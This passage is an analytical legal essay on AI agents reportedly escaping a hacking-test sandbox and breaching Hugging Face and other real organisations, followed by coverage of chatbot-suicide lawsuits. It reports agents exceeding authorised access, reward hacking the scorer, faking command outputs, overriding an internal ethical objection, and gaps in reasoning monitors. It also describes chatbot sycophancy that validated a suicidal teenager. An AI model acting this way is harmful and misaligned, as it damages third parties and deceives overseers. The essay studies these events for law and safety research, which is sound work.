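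| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI discovers an administrator-level takeover and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
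| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Accounts from the first weeks differ from these dates. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, dates the escape to 9 July and puts the length of the attack at under two days. One agent found another way out on 9 July, but OpenAI's log shows agents on an outside website just after midnight on the 8th. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the length of the attack as "a matter of hours". That fits only the period between the first command on a Hugging Face machine and administrator-level access, which was thirteen hours or less. Hugging Face first counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The Decoder gives the company's later forensic figure of roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, which agrees with OpenAI's dates. KQED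 also repeats a press report that three models were involved. OpenAI's final account lists two, and Greenblatt estimates that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The rest came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

A one-day difference in July matters little, but the May and June entries are very important to a lawyer because they bear on what OpenAI knew before Hugging Face lost anything.

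OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had got into the real systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The models were doing exercises in a test environment supplied by another firm, Irregular. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

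In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched that of a real website. It attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the roughly one hour it was available. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

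### Answers they already had

Safety researchers call what OpenAI's agents were doing reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended. Researchers have known about it for at least a decade in much simpler systems, including a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course.

ExploitGym partly anticipated the problem. It warns that some of its tasks might be impossible, and its scoring rule requires a model to find the flag through the intended flaw, a condition needed only if some models might get the flag another way. Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce them without solving the tasks. Some of them then read the paper and the code online and concluded that flags obtained this way would not count.

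OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own version of the scorer never checked the agents' method. Greenblatt found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Much of the intrusion was therefore an attempt to get past a check that did not exist, and it added nothing to the agents' scores.

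OpenAI traces this persistence to the impossible tasks and to training. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up there. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received its reward. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

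A machine learning researcher would see this as a failure mode that training can produce. A model that is rewarded for getting around obstacles, but not for reporting that a task is broken, will probably behave this way again on other tasks. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task cannot be done.

Outside investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, and their findings support this account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded almost everything else, including the earlier warnings, the state of the safeguards and the extent of the damage. The explanation that training led to the behaviour therefore rests on OpenAI's own review. So does its statement that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.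 No such monitor was running on these tests. OpenAI improved the monitors afterwards to catch the behaviour that occurred, so the claim is weaker evidence than it seems of what ordinary monitoring would have achieved in July.

Hugging Face appears in this reading almost only as the place where the answers might be. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists, apologised to its users and advised them to change their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. The staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. A safety researcher can fully explain why the agents acted as they did without asking who should pay for the response.

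### Human hubris

Some commentators rejected the talk of a rogue AI. Cohen and colleagues quote the view that it was "a case of human hubris", because people had decided to switch the safeguards off. OpenAI's other decisions give this view considerable support. It gave many agents the same credential for the package server, ran hacking tests without monitors it already used elsewhere, and let a run continue after tracing an alarm to it. In later experiments, giving a model OpenAI's usual customer-facing software and instructions could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Daria Kim's warning that the word "autonomous" can hide a human cause applies especially well here.

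Anthropic made a similar argument about its own incidents. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, so it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools.

But carelessness explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. With the filters off, OpenAI's models were free to hack the targets in the test, and Hugging Face was not one of them. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on a message board. Other agents read the same board, described what was happening as unethical, and declined to take part. Human error created much the same conditions for all of them, so it can't be the whole explanation.

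The Opus 4.7 runs also fit Anthropic's account poorly. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. The open connection was certainly an operational failure, but continuing after the evidence changed looks more like misalignment, in the sense of using means that the developer did not intend. Anthropic points out that its newest model did stop, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

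Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical post-mortem, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal lawyer would see that as close to a defence, but it gives a safety researcher little comfort, because a system can do the same damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue in some cases. For most of its offences, they must show that someone accessed a protected computer without authorisation and with the required state of mind, and that a particular result followed. In practice, almost any machine connected to the internet is a protected computer, so that element is easy to prove.

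It would also be fairly easy to show that the agents' access was unauthorised. Hugging Face invites the public to upload datasets, and a defendant could try to argue that this invitation covered the agents. *United States v. Morris* (1991) is a good answer to that argument. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet, partly through ordinary mail and directory services. The Second Circuit held that his access was unauthorised because he had not used those services for anything like their intended function. Giving users the company's passwords is plainly not an intended function of Hugging Face's data processing.

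The results that the Act's offences require are also easy to find. One offence covers obtaining information, and the agents took four private repositories. Others cover damage, which means impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Agents changed a private code repository and set up their own programs on Hugging Face's machines, and the company had to rebuild some of those machines.

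The Act is difficult to apply here because it punishes a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. An AI agent is not a legal person. OpenAI is one, but a company acts through people, and OpenAI says nobody there meant the models to enter Hugging Face. A separate offence requires an intent to defraud, which fits this case even less well because the agents were mostly trying to deceive a scoring program.

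Cohen and colleagues look for a way round this in the recklessness clause, § 1030(a)(5)(B). They suggest that a company could be reckless if it disables the safeguards on a highly capable model, sets it to work exploiting software, and leaves it some path to the outside. That is plausibly reckless, but the clause applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access, which OpenAI did not intend. A neighbouring clause does not require even recklessness about the damage, but it also requires intentional access.

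The same gap limits the precedents. Morris wanted his program to spread unnoticed and do no harm, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and computers across the country stopped working. The court held that the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the access. This makes *Morris* a strong authority for punishing damage that a program's author neither directed nor wanted. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), which Cohen and colleagues also cite, Porsche sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage. The court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent, but Porsche had meant to send the update. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a claim is available whether one blames a rogue AI or human hubris, but they give too little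 attention to the word "intentionally".

A prosecutor would do better to focus on what OpenAI's staff knew. Criminal law sometimes treats a person who is practically certain of a result as having intended it. By the end of May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, staff knew that an ExploitGym run was using the package server as a message board and as a route into the internal network. But staff could know that agents can get out without being practically certain that they would break into another company. The knowledge was also scattered, since the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board. A safety researcher would treat that as a failure to pass on warnings, while a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's.

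People who suffer damage or loss from a violation can sue under the Act, but not for the negligent design of software. A plaintiff therefore cannot use the Act to sue merely over the failure to build a better sandbox.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the attorney general to prioritise cases under the Act against people who use AI to break into computers. The order makes an investigation more likely but does not change what a prosecutor has to prove. As of August, when Cohen and colleagues wrote, no court had decided how to determine intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

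### The plaintiff and the victim

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court under California's computer crime law, although the nonprofit itself had not been hacked. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the legal theory. The state law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission gets into a computer system or causes someone else to do so. A California statute in force since January also stops a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

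The statute about autonomy removes the most obvious defence, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". This is presumably why the complaint emphasises what the company knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control.

The nonprofit may also have trouble showing that it has the right to sue, because California's computer crime law gives that right to the owner of the computers. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and afterwards behaved more like a partner than an opponent. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of its involvement included thanks from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, and OpenAI gave the company special access to its models for security work. A victim may have good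 commercial reasons not to sue one of the most important firms in its industry. If it doesn't sue, a court may never examine the facts that would be most useful to other companies.

In Anthropic's case, two organisations had a possible claim, perhaps for months, without knowing that anything had happened to them.

### The gap in English law

In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the English law firm Mishcon de Reya considers how the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply to the intrusion. Section 1, the basic English hacking offence, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access. The firm sees a possible gap where the complaint is that a company was negligent or reckless in containing its system, and asks whether carelessly releasing such a system should be an offence.

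The Act does punish recklessness about consequences. Section 3 covers recklessness about whether an act will impair a computer, and section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers recklessness about whether it will cause serious damage. Under both sections, the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised. English and American law thus have much the same structure. Both statutes suit a human intruder who intends to break in and may not care about the consequences, but they were not written for someone who intends to contain a program and is careless about it.

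That gap concerns crime. A civil claim for negligence would turn on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's question, whether acts of that kind were foreseeable.

### Carelessness as a civil wrong

Negligence fits these events better than hacking law does because it does not require intent. The argument would depend largely on foreseeability. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one of Herbert-Voss's topics at the company had been models hacking their way through the infrastructure they use. By 26 May agents had already reached the internet, so nobody at OpenAI needed to guess at the probability (Hand's P) that they would, though it was still uncertain what they would do there. The burden of one obvious precaution also looks modest. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, and could have done the same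 for its hacking tests.

OpenAI would have defenses to a negligence claim. Even the company that makes the package server did not know about its flaws. Hugging Face's own software had flaws, and its users had left credentials in public, so a court might divide the loss, as Hand's court did. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, and this could be the harder obstacle to a claim. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so contract terms might govern part of the dispute.

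A safety researcher would probably find OpenAI's incident more alarming than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's models defeated a barrier that people had built and tested. A lawyer may well find negligence easier to prove in Anthropic's incidents. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked whether the connection was closed, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Hand's formula is most useful when someone has left out an easy precaution. Anthropic's incidents did less damage, though, so there would be less to claim.

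Both disclosures make it harder for the next company to plead ignorance. Mishcon de Reya expects that a company in OpenAI's position would now struggle to argue that the consequences were unforeseeable, and Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, told clients after Anthropic's report that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Publishing a failure helps to raise the standard of care for other companies, and is one way that safety researchers' findings can influence the law.

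The firms' practical advice differs in how directly it addresses the technology. Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies document each decision about safeguards before they make it. Mishcon de Reya wants organisations to consider what a system might do in pursuit of its objective, beyond its intended uses, and warns that a company that defends itself by accessing other people's systems could also break hacking law. OpenAI, by comparison, now isolates risky tests behind several independent barriers, monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. A written record would not have stopped an agent, but somebody who had to list every route from the test to the internet might have noticed Anthropic's open connection.

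### Who had to be told

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. It may not have been required to tell the state of California.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring is also covered if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

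KQED reported that the intrusion fell outside the law because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first two reasons look right, but the third is more open to argument. ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, and OpenAI had not designed it to test whether they would deceive OpenAI. The agents did fake some of their own records. Greenblatt reports false command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, though these were easy to spot and were mostly aimed at fooling the automated scorer. A lawyer for the state could argue that the scorer is part of the developer's monitoring. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that cheating on a test does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that might be enough to win.

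Lawmakers had reasons to keep the definition narrow. According to KQED, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and signed this one only after its supporters had softened it. Still, the definition mostly covers failures only after they have caused deaths or enormous losses, and a safety researcher would want to hear about them well before that. The better example is from May and June, when agents escaped onto the internet and took over an internal server. Outsiders learned of it only because a later escape hit a company that noticed. No law in force requires developers to publish such failures. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any when KQED wrote, which is little evidence of how often they happen elsewhere.

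The European Union's rules are broader but have a different gap. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, so that laboratories can experiment without regulatory approval. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and these agents were outside it by accident. On a plain reading, the Act therefore exempts a test of a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, whatever the model does to other people's computers.

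There are at least two arguments against applying the exemption. First, OpenAI sells GPT-5.6, and agents running on a version of it took part in the intrusion, if only in a small way. Second, the Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking who suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act reaches that far. The dispute matters beyond this case because, if the exemption applies, the Act covers a model least when its developer is still finding out what it can do.

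The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the intrusion. In September The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was also looking into an episode in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website, and that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the Euronews reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Among other things, it wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

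Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was still assessing the two companies' replies.

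## Chatbots and suicide: the suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The parents of two teenage boys who died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots have sued the companies behind them. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in a San Francisco court in August 2025.

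### What the parents allege

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many of them designed by other users. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account in a 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Garcia, her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations became sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the same character shortly before he died.

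Garcia claimed that the app's design was defective, that its makers had been negligent in releasing it, and that they had failed to warn parents. She also alleged that the app was deceptive because many characters insisted they were real people and some posed as licensed therapists. She sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model.

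The Raines' lawyers set out their case in the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it and had told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the model, GPT-4o, gave him information about methods, validated his plans, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs and offered to draft a farewell note. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

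The Raines make seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The others are wrongful death, a breach of California's unfair competition law, and a "survival action" for the claims Adam could have brought himself.

A California jury can find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The second test is close to Hand's weighing, with the cost and drawbacks of a safer design as the burden. Under that test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

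The Raines say OpenAI had a safer design and gave it up. ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. From 2022 until May 2024, OpenAI's written rules for the model also required it to refuse requests for self-harm content. The Raines say OpenAI replaced that rule five days before GPT-4o's launch with instructions to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take extra care.

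A flat refusal isn't obviously safer, though, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts and is told "I can't answer that" may stop asking for help. There are other options between refusing and continuing the conversation for months. Which response helps most is an empirical question, and a jury would have to answer it mainly from the testimony of competing experts.

### The ruling that let Garcia's case proceed

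In May 2025, Conway ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. She threw out one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed. A judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app harmed anyone.

The defendants argued that they had no legal duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law ordinarily imposes that duty only on someone who has taken custody of the person, such as a hospital, and Conway found no authority for extending it to an app. She nevertheless found that the defendants owed a duty because, by releasing Character.AI to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

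She based foreseeability on Garcia's allegations about what the defendants knew. One was that Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 machine learning paper. Google had refused to release the founders' previous chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. The paper's warning about language models in general thus helped to establish a company's duty to the boy.

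### Product or speech

Garcia could have lost most or all of her case if the court had found that the chatbot was not a product or that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its words. Strict product liability applies only to products, so if the chatbot was a service or a set of ideas, she would have had to prove negligence, meaning carelessness. The First Amendment was the greater threat because it could defeat the negligence claims as well.

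American courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected claims that a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book led a young person to violence or suicide. But they separate the idea from the thing that delivers it. In a Florida case over a road accident, the plaintiff blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how the app worked.

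Conway made the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia objected to what the characters had written, but also to the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or block indecent content, and the programming that gave characters human mannerisms.

She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why the two were alike as expression. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave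 decisions about content to a language model.

The company had considerable precedent on its side. Its lawyers, as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argued that courts had consistently dismissed such claims, including some over a minor's suicide. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a miss. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from FIRE, a group that defends free expression, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The concern is serious because if a developer can owe damages whenever a conversation about despair ends badly, it has a reason to stop adults from discussing despair at all.

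A chatbot composes each reply for one person, partly from what that person has disclosed, whereas the novelists and game designers in the older cases wrote finished works for a general audience. This makes harm to a particular user more foreseeable. The reply could still be speech, since a letter to one reader is plainly speech too.

The line between the app and its ideas is hard for a machine learning researcher to draw. Age checks are clearly part of the app, since they are separate from the model. A tendency to agree with the user is harder to classify because it comes from training, which is a design decision, but reaches the user only as words. The Raines stress that OpenAI deliberately wrote rules for how ChatGPT should behave, which helps to show that it chose the design. But on Barrett's reasoning, those rules also make the replies look more like the expression of a human choice,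 which would help OpenAI's lawyers.

No appeals court has resolved the question. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune reported that the agreement covered several families and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Other courts can follow Conway's ruling but don't have to. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has since raised the First Amendment in a federal suit by a widow who believes that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

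### How a chatbot learns to agree

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text. Then people compare pairs of its replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If people favour agreement over correction even some of the time, this process rewards agreement. Researchers call the result sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that models trained on their judgments sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

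In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that the new signal had weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check, and that the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update released on 25 April, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so the admission is weak evidence about the version he used. It is better evidence that OpenAI was not checking for sycophancy. Sycophancy does the most damage where a user's own judgment is worst. A model that overpraises an essay wastes a student's time, but the same tendency can lead it to endorse a suicidal teenager's belief that life is pointless.

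The other failure mode is that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of messages, the established tone and the user's framing may influence the next reply more than the model's safety training, which mostly used short examples.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a model that points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentions both the suit and OpenAI's statement.

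OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but did not give a date. The date could determine the outcome of the failure-to-warn claims, since a company has to warn only of dangers it knew about or could have discovered when it supplied the product.

The Raines also cite test results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published earlier that month. GPT-4o had scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on tests with a single harmful prompt, but 73.5% on tests with several turns of dialogue. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before release. The two tests used different conversations, so length may not explain the whole drop, but the 100% score was a poor guide to how the model would behave with someone who talked to it for hours.

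### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the suit, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI emphasises that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also cites messages in which he described reaching out to people in his life. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get round the safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the company's claim that his own "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT was among the causes.

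The misuse argument depends heavily on whether the misuse was foreseeable, because a manufacturer is generally liable for misuse that it should have expected. It is fairly predictable that a teenager will tell a chatbot that an alarming question is for a story, even if doing so breaks the terms of use.

The 100 referrals are stronger evidence, because they show that a safeguard worked many times and that Adam Raine had repeatedly read advice to seek help. A lawyer for OpenAI could present them as warnings. A safety researcher would want to see what came after each one, because a model that gives a hotline number and then answers the dangerous question has failed, even if the referral is counted as a success.

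### What the rates measure

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often these conversations happen and how well its models handle them.

| What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| Previous version of GPT-5: share of replies meeting OpenAI's standard in difficult test conversations | 77% |
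| October version of GPT-5, on the same test | 91% |
| October version of GPT-5 against GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% fewer undesirable replies |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure does not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In government surveys, about one in twenty American adults reports having had serious suicidal thoughts in the past year, and many of them now use chatbots. To learn whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI's figures don't include such a group.

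The 91% comes from more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, and software did the grading. Ordinary conversations are probably easier, so it would be wrong to take 9% of 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week. The figure also doesn't measure how bad the failures were, since a slightly cold reply counts the same as one that encourages suicide.

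A newer, independent test gives some reason for caution. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, showed its crisis message unpredictably. The message appeared more often for patients who described no specific method than for those who did, the reverse of what a clinician would want. The researchers tested a different product with invented patients, so their results can't replace the 91%, but they did not rely on OpenAI's test cases.

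### What a jury can do with 91%

A jury in the Raines' case would have to decide whether GPT-4o's design caused Adam Raine's death. The 91% figure is for a model that OpenAI released six months after he died. Even a figure for GPT-4o would add little about what happened to him, because the jurors would have his conversations and could judge the replies directly.

The harder step is from bad replies to the death. Jurors have to decide whether he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, or at least whether its answers were a substantial factor in his death. No compliance rate speaks to that. In cases about drugs and chemicals, lawyers sometimes bridge the gap with the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people. If the exposure only adds cases, the chance that it caused a given case is roughly

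(RR − 1) / RR.

At a relative risk (RR) of 2, 50% of cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure, which is why some courts look for an RR above 2 before they accept that an exposure more likely than not caused an illness. At an RR of 1.5, the share is one in three. An RR for chatbots and suicide can't be calculated from OpenAI's rates, so the families have to argue from transcripts, timing and expert testimony.

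The 91% is more useful as evidence of whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI raised the figure from 77% to 91% between two versions of the same model, apparently without making it useless for other purposes. A plaintiff would argue that OpenAI could have done similar work earlier, but the rules of evidence may limit that argument. Most American courts do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective, partly so that companies are not afraid to fix things. California applies the rule to negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. The Raines plead both, so a judge could let jurors consider the improvement on some claims and tell them to ignore it on others.

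### What one plaintiff tells a researcher

One death shows that this kind of failure can happen, and researchers can learn a good deal from how it unfolded, but it gives almost no information about how common the failure is. The Raines' case became public because their son died and they found both his conversations and a law firm willing to sue. Conversations that helped users don't lead to lawsuits, and neither do harmful ones that relatives never saw.

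Tests, by contrast, can miss rare disasters entirely. If researchers drew 1,000 conversations at random from those of suicidal users and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. (By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials with no failures is roughly 3/*n*.) Among 1.2 million people a week, 0.3% would be 3,600. A perfect score on such a test is therefore compatible with many deaths, and OpenAI's actual test did not use a random sample.

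The Raines' suit documented a seven-month relationship, which single-prompt tests could never have covered. By the Raines' account, OpenAI's moderation software rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph Adam sent at 0%, despite months of explicit messages before it. The software judged each item separately, and nothing that could have acted on the accumulated warnings did so. An engineer could test for this failure or build a monitor that follows a user over weeks, though such a monitor would collect very sensitive information about people who are in no danger.

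Unlike any suit, OpenAI's measurements could show the scale of the problem and include users who have no claim because nothing irreversible has happened to them. The measurements also showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. Delusions are now part of the litigation too. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced false beliefs as well as suicidal thoughts.

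### The suits in December 2026

Character.AI barred under-18s from conversing with its chatbots in the autumn of 2025 (Nolan 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). On 12 October 2026 the company announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and would seek a buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes the company's reference to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy ordinarily halts lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants seeking payment alongside its other creditors. This is a weakness of relying on liability for safety, and one reason plaintiffs want a defendant like Google in the case.

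In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of the cases against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, so that one judge can handle the shared questions before trial. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, explains in its *Case Update* that the twelve cases came from several California counties and all concern GPT-4o. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June by the mother of Alice Carrier, makes the same seven claims as the Raines' complaint. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from about the same date, describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

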